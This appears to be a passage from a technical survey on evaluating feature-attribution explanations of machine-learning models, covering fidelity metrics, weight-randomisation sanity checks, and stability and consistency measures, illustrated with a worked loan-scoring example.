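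The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their analysis of fidelity metrics for the related reason that it intervenes on the model itself, while the metrics they study compare the outputs of a fixed model. Suppose a bank's model uses only the salary proof, and nearly every past applicant with a salary proof also had a savings proof. An explanation that names the salary proof is correct. But if the evaluator deletes that column and retrains, the new model uses the savings proof instead and loses almost no accuracy, so the explanation gets no credit under ROAR. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which features carry irreplaceable information in a dataset than to finding why one existing model gave one output. It also takes a lot of computation, because every explanation method and every share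 of removed pixels needs its own retrained network.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified another problem. If an explanation marks the exact outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise, so its accuracy stays high and a good explanation looks bad. Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. The averaging hides the edges of the hole, and the noise makes the filled area harder to recognise by its smoothness.

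ROAD needs no retraining, so it tests the original network. Rong and colleagues found that its ranking of explanation methods depended much less on whether the test removed the most important or the least important pixels first. They also reported that it used up to 99% less computation than ROAR. But ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels resembling each other. The columns of a loan table have no such neighbours, so an evaluator who works with tables still has to choose a baseline value.

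### The choice of baseline value

That choice can reverse a ranking, as it did for comprehensiveness when the baseline applicant already had a salary proof. The same baseline also reverses the deletion ranking, with both explanations unchanged. A's score rises from 0.3875 to 0.8375 and B's from 0.5625 to 0.7125. Lower scores are better, so B now ranks above A.

An evaluator can repeat the fidelity test with a second plausible baseline. If the ranking of the explanations changes, the first ranking depended partly on the choice of baseline.

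Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, describe a way to choose baselines for models that read scanned documents such as forms and receipts. These models use the words, their positions and sometimes the page image, and each type of input needs its own baseline. A word can be replaced with the marker for a hidden word, the marker for empty space or a row of zeros. The researchers replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features with each candidate, measured how much the model's performance fell, and kept the candidate with the smallest average fall. They reason that every candidate removes information, so any extra fall probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. For LayoutLMv3, which reads text, layout and image together, performance fell least with the hidden-word marker for text and the average image for pictures.

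The smallest fall is a good guide for choosing among candidates only if they all remove the information completely. A lightly blurred patch would also cause a small fall, but only because it leaves some of the information in place. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blurring in their deletion test for this reason.

Saifullah and colleagues also used the same baselines to compute the explanations and to test them. This avoids the mismatch in the loan example, but it may favor methods that work by removing features, because the test closely repeats their procedure. Occlusion, which did best overall, works this way, replacing a sliding window of features with baseline values. Any such advantage cannot explain the whole ranking, because raw attention, which is taken from inside the network and uses no baseline, was also among the top four for fidelity.

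### Comparing a score with random order

Even with a sensible baseline, a fidelity score means little on its own. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) demonstrate this in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, where they compare several attribution methods on a model of mobile-phone prices and a model of retail order quantities. Their deletion score is the average absolute change in the prediction as they set features to the baseline in order of importance, so a higher score is better. As a control, they also delete the features in 20 random orders and average the results.

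| Model | Best attribution | Random order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone prices | 0.980 | 0.666 | 0.314 |
| Retail orders | 0.412 | 0.325 | 0.087 |

The score is in the units of the prediction and its maximum is not 1, so a score of 0.980 is not necessarily almost perfect. Removing features in a random order gets 68% of that score on phone prices and 79% of the best score on retail orders. Random orders score this well partly because the score averages over the whole path, and every path ends with all the features removed.

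The control also helps judge the gaps between methods. On retail orders, the three attribution methods scored 0.412, 0.390 and 0.380. The gap between the best and worst is 0.032, while the worst is only 0.055 above random order. The spread of the random scores would also be worth reporting, because an average does not show how often a single random order beats an explanation.

On phone prices, all three methods scored exactly 0.980 because they ranked the features identically. Yet they gave the main camera 7%, 13% and 15% of the credit. Random controls cannot reveal a difference like this, because deletion uses only the order of the attributions, not their sizes.

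For the loan model, we can compute the random-order control exactly by averaging over all 24 orders, which gives a deletion score of about 0.54. A's 0.39 is clearly better than random, but B's 0.56 is slightly worse. A also beats random on insertion, where higher is better, and B again falls short: random order averages 0.76, A gets 0.81 and B gets 0.64. Someone who saw only B's scores could not tell that a shuffled list would probably have done as well.

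The remedy is to report the score minus its random control, as Saifullah and colleagues do for deletion. A developer can still game any score by training an explainer to maximise it, as Møller and colleagues openly did with the insertion curve.

### Tests with known answers

An evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties by testing explainers on cases where the right explanation is known. One way to create such cases is to alter a dataset so that some features become especially useful for predicting the label. A good explainer should then name those features. But a model trained on the altered data may reach the same accuracy using other features, in which case an explainer that describes the model correctly will fail the test.

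Transparent models solve this problem because the evaluator can read the answer from the model. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, use models that are sums of separate parts. Each part may combine several features in a complicated way, but its exact contribution to the output is known. An explainer usually gives one number per feature, so its numbers may not match the parts one to one. The researchers therefore group the features that share a part and compare the totals for each group.

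The loan model has this form. Measured from the all-zero baseline, the two proofs together contribute 0.60, the clean record 0.20 and the account 0.05. A gives the proofs 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, which is correct, while B gives them 0, an error of 0.60. Both give the correct values for the other two parts. Unlike most of the removal tests, this comparison does not depend on how many features the evaluator removes at a time.

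With grouping, an explanation could put all the features into one group and get the total right while explaining nothing. To detect this, Carmichael and Scheirer also measure the average overlap between the features in the explanation's terms and those in the model's parts. The overlap is 0.83 for both A and B, but 0.33 for an explanation that credits the whole output to all four features at once.

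One study tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on thousands of randomly generated formulas and on several kinds of trained model. SHAP did best, but every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. The study also found that an explanation can reproduce the model's output accurately and still credit the wrong features, which is a reason not to rely on local fit alone.

Their test does not measure how an explanation divides credit within a group. An explanation that gave the salary proof 0.60 and the savings proof 0 would pass. Most deep networks are also one large interaction among all their inputs, so every input would fall into a single group. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that the comparison would then be uninformative. An explainer's success on additive models is encouraging, but it may not carry over to the networks people most want to explain.

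Researchers can also test the metrics on models whose correct explanations are known. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, and in this study each test used a single pixel. The explanation listed the pixels tested along the tree's path and weighted each by how well its test separated the training examples. The researchers considered this explanation perfect, so a sound metric should have given it a perfect score. They ran the experiment on images with a plain black background and then with textured backgrounds, where blacked-out pixels look more out of place.

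| Metric | Expected value | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86.3 million |

Faithfulness correlation is the correlation measure described earlier, which removes random subsets of features. Faithfulness estimate is similar but removes one region at a time, and region perturbation is a deletion test on image patches. None of the four metrics gave the expected value on either dataset, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current fidelity metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

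That conclusion seems too strong, because the explanation was perfect only in that it correctly listed the pixels the tree had used, while the metrics measure how the output changes when pixels change. If the tree used a pixel that was already black, blacking it out changes nothing, so it is not an error for a metric to give that pixel no credit. Region perturbation measures an average fall in the output, so its best possible value depends on the model and need not be 1.

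The infidelity figure has a different cause. The labels in these datasets lie between about −0.92 and 0.92, and a tree's output is an average of training labels, so no change to an image can move the output by more than about 1.8. The average squared error of 86 million must therefore come from the predicted changes, some of which must be in the thousands. Infidelity is calculated as if the attributions predicted changes in the output, but they were weights for how useful each test was in training.

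The fall in the two correlations is harder to dismiss, since correlation does not depend on units. Faithfulness correlation dropped from 0.79 to 0.30 when the background became textured, which fits the researchers' view that unrealistic inputs distort the scores. However, each dataset had its own tree, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background.

### Scrambling the model's weights

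Another test needs neither a correct answer nor a baseline value. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they explained the same image again and compared the new heatmap with the original. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change. If the heatmap looks much the same, it probably reflects the image more than the model.

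Some popular methods failed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that produces sharp, attractive pictures, changed little when the upper layers were random, while plain gradients did change. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. The test is still used, and Møller and colleagues report that their new method passes it.

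Later work made the results harder to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) showed that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and these responses are likely to keep a large effect on the output even through the random weights above them. A correct explanation of the scrambled network should therefore still resemble the original explanation to some extent. The paper also showed that heatmaps of uninformative noise easily get high scores, because noise differs from one run to the next whether or not the network changes.

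If the evaluator treats a larger change as a better result, an accurate method can therefore score badly and a useless one well. The test works better as a rough filter, because an explanation that stays the same after all the weights have changed cannot be describing what the model learned. Passing is only weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. If an evaluator scrambled all the weights in the loan formula, B would pass because it would change with the weights on the clean record and the account. If the evaluator changed only the 0.60 weight on the proofs, B would stay the same, even though that weight produces most of the score.

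### How far the metrics agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) applied statistical reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to fidelity metrics. One test checks whether a metric ranks the explanation methods in the same order on different images. Another checks whether a metric's scores for one explanation method rise and fall with its scores for another across images. The last checks whether different fidelity metrics correlate, as they should if they measure the same thing.

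The researchers applied these tests to region perturbation and faithfulness estimate, and judged both unreliable. Rankings varied from image to image and changed with details such as the value that replaced the removed pixels. The variation between images may arise because one method really is better for some images and another for others. Even so, a ranking based on a handful of images is weak evidence of which method is better overall. The low correlation between metrics suggests that they do not measure a single quantity called fidelity.

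Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement in a larger comparison of 13 explanation methods across four models and eight datasets. The rankings of explanation methods by deletion score, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and sufficiency were strongly correlated. Some of this agreement may come from using the same baselines and the same grouping of features for every metric. Using a different baseline for each metric might reduce it.

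Two metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, did not correlate with any of the others. Monotonicity is pass or fail, and a single small reversal in an otherwise steady curve fails an explanation, so nearly every explanation got 0. All the methods except the two based on attention got almost identical infidelity scores. Saifullah and colleagues computed infidelity by adding noise directly to the inputs, while most of the other metrics replaced whole words or image patches with baseline values. Their result is therefore good evidence against noise-based infidelity for document models, but weaker evidence against the version in the loan example, which switches features off completely.

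Many differences between explanation methods were also not statistically significant, even when their average ranks looked far apart. The researchers recommend testing on several datasets and models before preferring one method to another.

### Whether the metrics ask the same question

Some disagreement remains even without noise or unrealistic inputs. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model of four yes-or-no features, whose output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They score three sets of attributions, treating the two features with the highest attributions in each set as the important ones.

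| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric, even though the model, the baseline and the number of named features are the same throughout. Every figure in the table is exact, so more data or more careful measurement could not resolve the disagreement.

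Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices in a metric's design: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and region perturbation, for example, differ only in the first choice, because comprehensiveness removes a single set of features and region perturbation removes larger and larger sets. Comprehensiveness counts only a fall in the score, while the prediction gap for important features counts movement in either direction. A feature that was holding the score down can therefore improve an explanation's prediction gap and worsen its comprehensiveness.

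These choices matter because the same explanation can be read in different ways. One that names only the salary proof could mean that the loan score depends on it, which is false, or that it is enough to earn most of the score, which is true. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading and sufficiency tests the second, so they should disagree here. Metrics such as infidelity test a third reading, that the attributions predict how much the output will change. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that fidelity is a shared but incomplete requirement, and that the evaluator has to complete it by deciding what the explanation is for.

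Other researchers, including Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, take the disagreement as a sign that the metrics are unreliable. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) suggest that fidelity may not be a sensible design goal, at least for networks that process graphs. Shanklin and colleagues have a good answer where the metrics test different claims, but they consider only metrics that judge an explanation by a fixed model's outputs, so it is not surprising that those metrics all share one standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks an explanation should match the network's internal computation would reject that standard, whichever comparisons were chosen.

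The results from document models do not fully support either view. Deletion scores, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation test three different claims, yet they agreed strongly, so metrics that test different claims need not produce different rankings. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both test whether attributions predict changes in the output, yet they did not agree at all. Shanklin and colleagues could reply that adding noise and replacing words are different comparisons and so test different claims, but if every change of procedure counts as a new claim, no disagreement could count against a metric. Noise-based infidelity also gave nearly the same score to most explanation methods, so it is a poor way to choose among them, whatever claim it tests.

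Fidelity metrics can disagree because a measurement is unreliable or because they measure different properties. An evaluator can often tell which by testing the same claim while varying details that should not matter, such as the random seed, the sample of images or the choice between two equally realistic baselines. If a metric's ranking of the explanations changes, the measurement is unreliable and needs more data or a better procedure. If each metric's ranking stays the same but the metrics still disagree, they probably measure different properties, and averaging their scores would hide which explanation is better for the reader's purpose.

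## Measuring stability: do similar inputs get similar explanations?

A stability test compares the explanations of inputs that lie close together. If the model treats these cases alike, conflicting explanations of them cannot all be correct. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, also argue that stability matters in practice because people use an explanation to predict what the model will do in slightly different cases. Those predictions are reliable only if the explanation stays roughly constant nearby.

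*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists three things an evaluator can vary: the input, the model and the explainer's settings. Stability, as defined earlier, concerns only changes to the input.

### From nearby inputs to a number

The evaluator first decides how close another input must be to count as similar. They then sample inputs from that neighbourhood, or search it for the input whose explanation differs most from the original, using the same explanation method and settings throughout. They measure how far each new explanation is from the original. In some tests, the evaluator discards neighbours that the model labels differently, since an approval and a refusal ought to have different explanations.

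Dai and colleagues use the simplest measure, an average:

average instability = average over m noisy copies x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the L1 distance ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences across features. Dai and colleagues use five copies of the input and add Gaussian noise to every feature.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the worst neighbour instead of the average, and divide by how far the input moved:

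local Lipschitz ratio = maximum over x′ within ε of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. The ratio uses the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, but it also works with L1.

Yeh and colleagues drop the division:

maximum sensitivity = maximum over x′ within r of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, keep a division but change both halves of it:

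relative stability = maximum over x′ with the same label of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / D(x, x′)

The numerator expresses each attribution's change as a fraction of its original value. The denominator, D, depends on the measure. For relative input stability, it is the percentage change in the input; for relative representation stability, the percentage change in the activations of the network's hidden layers; and for relative output stability, the absolute change in the model's raw output. A small minimum value for D prevents division by zero. Despite the names, a higher value on any of these measures means a less stable explanation.

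### Two applicants on either side of a switch

The loan model's inputs can change slightly if each proof takes any value from 0 to 1, according to how much of the required amount the document covers. An applicant with a salary proof of 0.90, a savings proof of 0.89, a clean record and a long-held account then scores 0.10 + 0.54 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.890. Only the larger proof counts, so the gradient is (0.60, 0, 0.20, 0.05).

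A second applicant has a savings proof of 0.91 and is otherwise identical. The score is 0.896, but savings is now the larger proof, and the gradient is (0, 0.60, 0.20, 0.05). The L1 distance between the two explanations is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.2. The input moved by 0.02, so the ratio is 60. (With L2 distances it is about 42.)

The other methods give these values for the two proofs. The attributions for the record and the account are the same for both applicants.

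| Method | Proofs, savings at 0.89 | Proofs, savings at 0.91 | L1 distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.60, 0 | 0, 0.60 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54, 0 | 0, 0.546 | 1.086 | 54.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.273, 0.267 | 0.270, 0.276 | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Removing one feature | 0.006, 0 | 0, 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.6 |

Integrated gradients is hardly better than the plain gradient, even though it averages over a path. The proof that is larger at the end of the path is larger along the whole path, so that proof is assigned all the credit. The credit is split evenly, as in the earlier example, only when the proofs are exactly tied.

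Shapley values and single-feature removal come out exactly equal, although single-feature removal still leaves most of the score unexplained.

### Average or maximum

The average instability across nearby inputs describes what most users will encounter, and a single outlier has only a limited effect on it. The maximum matters more to the person whose input is that outlier, and to anyone worried that somebody will choose such an input on purpose.

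The average and maximum instability can differ widely. If the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every feature of the first applicant, about 8% of the noisy copies land on the other side of the switch. The gradient's average instability is then 0.094, while its maximum is 1.2. With only five copies, there is about a two in three chance that none lands on the other side, and the score is then 0, which means perfect stability.

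A maximum taken over a sample is therefore only a lower bound on the true maximum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead use an automated search for the worst neighbour, with 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because those run more slowly. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, which should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable, but they still came out less stable than the gradient methods.

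The choice between the ratio and the plain maximum matters most near a switch. The worst neighbour of the first applicant has a savings proof just above 0.90, which gives an L1 ratio of nearly 120. For an applicant with a savings proof of 0.899, the ratio is nearly 1,200, and it grows without limit as the two proofs approach a tie. Maximum sensitivity stays at 1.2 throughout, which is why Yeh and colleagues prefer it. Many neural networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, so these networks contain many such switches.

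### Separating the model's instability from the explainer's

The gradient is correct on both sides of the switch. At 0.89, improving the salary proof would raise the score and slightly improving the savings proof would not, and at 0.91 the reverse is true. An applicant who wants to know which document to improve therefore needs the explanation to change, but one who wants to know what earned the score does not, because the two documents are almost interchangeable in both cases.

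The model's output changes gradually here, but its slopes change abruptly. Shapley values depend on outputs, so they change gradually too, and their ratio of 0.6 is no more than the model's steepest slope. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that the more likely a model is to be smooth around its inputs, the stronger the stability guarantees for SHAP, RISE and some other explainers. For gradients to be stable, the slopes would also have to change gradually. Sarpong and Commey note that in practice raw gradients are not even continuous, let alone Lipschitz.

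*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) splits the change in a path-based attribution into two parts, one due to changes in the model's output along the path and the other due to the method dividing the credit differently. For integrated gradients in the table above, the first part is 0.006, the rise in the score. The second is 1.08, because one proof loses 0.54 of credit and the other gains it. Any explanation that adds up to the score must change by at least 0.006, so only the 1.08 is open to criticism.

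Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour varies, so they divide the change in the explanation by a change inside the model or in its output. In plain distances, the gradient moves 200 times as far as the score (1.2 / 0.006) and the Shapley values move twice as far, so the gradient looks unstable. It can look more stable when the divisor is the relative change in a hidden layer. A network might compute the larger proof as savings + max(0, salary − savings). The hidden unit for the second term goes from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%, and a complete swap of the credit looks proportionate to that. Another network might compute the same maximum as salary + max(0, savings − salary). Its hidden unit goes from 0 to 0.01, so the percentage change is undefined. Relative representation stability can therefore differ between two networks that always give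 the same score.

An unchanged output does not mean the explanation should stay the same either. If the original applicant, with both proofs at 1, loses the salary proof, the score stays at 0.95, but the Shapley values for the proofs go from (0.30, 0.30) to (0, 0.60). That change is right, because the applicant no longer has a second proof as backup. Relative output stability would divide the change by the metric's small minimum denominator and produce a huge value.

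In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) change which inputs count as similar, rather than the formula for stability. They object that the usual tests penalise the explainer for the model's weaknesses. In one of their examples, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel produced pictures that looked like the original, but the classifier got about half of them wrong. With noise of up to 0.06, it got 85% wrong. They therefore count an input as similar only if it is close to the original and the model's raw score for the predicted class is also close. They then average the L2 distance between explanations over these inputs. Finding the inputs takes a lot of work, because they train a separate image generator for every input tested.

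Their definition removes neighbours that the model treats differently, which seems a clear improvement. But the two loan applicants' scores differ by only 0.006, so they would still count as similar, and the measure would still penalise the gradient for a switch that occurs in the model.

How stable an explanation should be probably depends on what it is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, with different noisy pixels mattering in different pictures. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see those pixels, even if they make the explanation unstable. But an explanation that leaves them out is more useful for learning about the subject of the pictures, and a user with that goal may reasonably want it to be more stable than the model.

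### How the scores mislead

Attributions on different scales, such as gradients and Shapley values, are as hard to compare for stability as for infidelity. Dividing all the gradients by 100 would cut their L1 distance from 1.2 to 0.012, matching the Shapley values, without making them more stable in a way readers would care about.

Agarwal and colleagues use percentages to try to solve this, but percentages fail when an attribution is 0, as it is for the savings proof under the gradient method, and become very large when it is close to 0. A safer correction is to divide the whole distance by the total size of the original attributions. That gives 1.2 / 0.85 = 1.41 for the gradient and 0.012 / 0.79 = 0.015 for the Shapley values. Single-feature removal gets 0.012 / 0.256 = 0.047, so it no longer ties with the Shapley values.

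Comparing only the ranking of the features also avoids the problem of scale, and Kiourti and colleagues list several measures that do this. These measures can exaggerate small differences when features are nearly tied. The salary proof has the highest Shapley value for one applicant (0.273 against 0.267), and the savings proof has the highest for the other (0.276 against 0.270). A test of whether the top feature is the same would record total disagreement.

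The most stable method can depend on how much noise is added. The table gives the average instability around the first applicant, with Gaussian noise added to all four features.

| Standard deviation of noise | Copies past the switch | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 8% | 0.094 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 24% | 0.288 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.566 | 0.097 |

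At the lowest noise level, the gradient is perfectly stable, and so more stable than the Shapley values, which always change slightly with the input. At every other level, the gradient is far less stable than they are. An evaluator who tests only one noise level could find either result, so it is worth testing several.

Stability also depends on how the inputs are changed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes a study in which Pawlicki disturbed the inputs to SHAP by shuffling values, inserting medians or adding Gaussian noise. Shuffling had the largest effect, and the results varied between datasets.

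Noise can also create impossible inputs, such as a value of 0.97 for a yes/no feature like whether an applicant has a clean record. For data like this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each case only with real cases from the test set that lie within the chosen distance. They did this with about 600 cases from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. This makes every comparison realistic, but a person with unusual features may have no neighbours, and the nearest real case may differ in ways that justify a different explanation.

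### What the measurements have found

The early demonstrations used images. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* cites Ghorbani and colleagues, who produced pairs of images that looked the same and got the same label but had vastly different explanations. In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola started with a photograph of a bull mastiff and searched for a similar image with the most different explanation. The image they found was mostly indistinguishable from the original, and the network's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap changed markedly. They also found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a simple linear classifier but varied considerably between some neighbouring points for a small neural network.

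These cases showed that fragile explanations exist, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get one, because the researchers searched for the nearby inputs that changed the explanation most.

Agarwal and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods on credit, bail and income data, using 50 altered copies of each of 100 cases. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) offers a reason by proving an upper limit on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz ratio that falls as the method adds wider noise. SmoothGrad's averaging may reduce fidelity somewhat.

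Average stability can hide differences between groups of people. Dai and colleagues compared stability between men and women, or between racial groups, in 36 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method. They found a statistically significant difference in five, three of which used plain gradients as the explanation method. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two, so this is modest evidence of a real disparity.

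Studies disagree on whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found SHAP the most stable by the local Lipschitz ratio and LIME apparently the least robust overall, although LIME's explanations were the most accurate. In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) computed the ratio for 100 cases from each of two medical datasets and found LIME more stable on both. LIME averaged 0.16 and SHAP 1.76 on heart disease, and 1.65 and 1.97 on the recurrence of thyroid cancer.

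The studies' set-ups differ enough to explain a reversal in their results. The 2021 study tested explanations of two simple models, logistic regression and naive Bayes, using three neighbours and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Corrales and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network on the heart data and a random forest on the thyroid data. Neither result supports a general claim that one method is more stable.

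The broadest recent comparison, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026), covered 32 datasets, drew 20 neighbours for each case and grouped the results by model accuracy. The table shows the averages for models with an F1 score of 90 to 95%, on cases that every model got right. The last column gives the faithfulness estimate, for which 1 is best.

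| Method | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.13 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.362 | 2.592 | 0.28 |
| Feature ablation | 0.641 | 3.531 | 0.82 |

Kernel SHAP is a sampled version of SHAP, and feature ablation removes one feature at a time. LIME is by far the most stable of the three and also the least faithful. Its results lean towards the extreme case of an explanation that is perfectly stable because it never changes. Pereira and colleagues suspect that LIME's neighbourhoods may sometimes have been too narrow to capture how the model behaves. But Corrales and colleagues found that LIME had both lower infidelity and better stability than SHAP, so a method can be more stable without being less faithful. Some of Kernel SHAP's instability probably comes from its random sampling.

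The maximum sensitivity figures need caution. LIME's maximum is smaller than its average, which is impossible if both come from the same draws. Feature ablation has the opposite problem elsewhere in the results. Its maximum reaches 72.610 in a group whose average sensitivity never exceeds 0.862, but a single value of 72.610 among 20 draws would raise the average to at least 3.6. The two measures must come from different draws or different calculations, so the maximums are better evidence that rare large jumps occur than of how large they are.

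Myana and colleagues report the largest improvement in stability. Their method follows the same path as integrated gradients but shares the credit at each step more evenly, and a setting called the temperature controls how evenly. Across eleven image networks, it was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, and its fidelity scores were about the same as those of the strongest rivals.

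Part of that gain may come from sharing credit evenly. With a temperature of 3, which Myana and colleagues found effective for several networks, the method gives the first loan applicant's four features 0.215, 0.191, 0.193 and 0.191. Moving the savings proof to 0.91 changes these values by only 0.05 in total, compared with 1.086 for integrated gradients. But the long-held account, which adds 0.05 to the score, gets almost as much credit as the salary proof. The comparison is a little unfair because the right temperature depends on the size of the model's gradients, and the loan model's are small. A lower temperature would separate the features better but also bring back more of the jump.

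## Measuring consistency: do repeated runs, other methods and equivalent models agree?

An explanation can change even when the input stays the same. The software may draw different random samples, an analyst may switch to another attribution method, or a bank may train another model that scores applicants equally well. Papers use "consistency" for agreement in any of these cases, but each case needs its own test.

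| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Input, model, method and settings | Random seed |
| Methods | Input and model | Attribution method |
| Models | Input, method and settings | Model, among those that predict about equally well |

As before, "consistency" on its own means agreement between repeated runs. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "stability" for the degree to which one prediction can get different explanations. The SHAP axiom called "consistency" concerns changes to the model, not random variation.

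### Repeated runs on one input

To test consistency, an evaluator explains the same input several times, changing only the random seed. Dai and colleagues measure how far the later runs are from the first:

inconsistency = average over m repeats of ‖φ₀(x) − φⱼ(x)‖₁

Here φ₀ is the list of attributions from the first run and φⱼ is the list from repeat j. Dai and colleagues use five repeats and compare each with the first run, so if that run is unusual, all five distances will be large. Averaging the distances over all 15 pairs of the six runs would depend less on any one run and require no extra runs.

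Explanation A is an exact calculation, but for a model with many features the software would draw a random sample of M orders instead. In each order the salary proof adds either 0.60 or 0, with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of its estimated Shapley value is therefore:

standard error = 0.30 / √M

The standard error of the estimate for the salary proof is 0.10 with 9 orders and 0.03 with 100. The exact value is 0.30, so an estimate of 0.20 or 0.40 would be unremarkable with 9 orders. Only the estimates for the two proofs vary between runs, because the clean record adds 0.20 and the account adds 0.05 in every order. The average L1 distance between two runs is about 0.22 with 9 orders and 0.07 with 100.

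An evaluator can also calculate the top-k overlap between runs, as in the comparison with known weights, and average it over all pairs. This overlap can be low even when the distance between runs is small. The two proofs are equally important, so chance decides which comes first. With an odd number of orders their estimates cannot tie, and two runs have the same top feature only half the time, whether they use 9 orders or 9,001. The top two features, taken together, become more stable as orders are added. The clean record displaces one of the proofs in about 18% of runs at 9 orders, and in about one run in 1,000 at 100 orders. A low overlap may therefore mean only that two features are nearly tied.

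Drawing more orders reduces the variation, but how the software draws them also matters. If it pairs each order with its reverse, each proof comes first exactly once per pair, and the estimate is 0.30 every time. For most real models, pairing would not remove all the variation. Averaging several runs works for any method. Conti and colleagues averaged ten runs of CID, their attribution method, which cuts the standard error by a factor of about 3.2. A user who runs such a method only once will get a noisier explanation.

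Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but doesn't remove the error in the estimate. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP's attributions also depend on which background cases the software samples to stand in for removed features. Suppose the bank draws ten past applicants as the background, some with an empty file and the rest with only a salary proof. If four of them have the salary proof, each of our applicant's proofs gets an exact Shapley value of 0.18. If six do, each gets 0.12. Sampling more feature orders cannot remove this difference, so a consistency test should also redraw the background if users' software does.

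### Two indices for LIME

LIME needs a slightly different test because it usually selects a few features before fitting their coefficients, and the results of both steps can vary between runs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes an index from 0 to 100 for each step.

The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. It is the top-k overlap, with k equal to the number of features LIME selects. For the Coefficients Stability Index, the evaluator calculates a 95% confidence interval for each feature's coefficient in every run that selected the feature. The feature's score is the share of pairs of these runs whose intervals overlap, and the index is the average score over all features.

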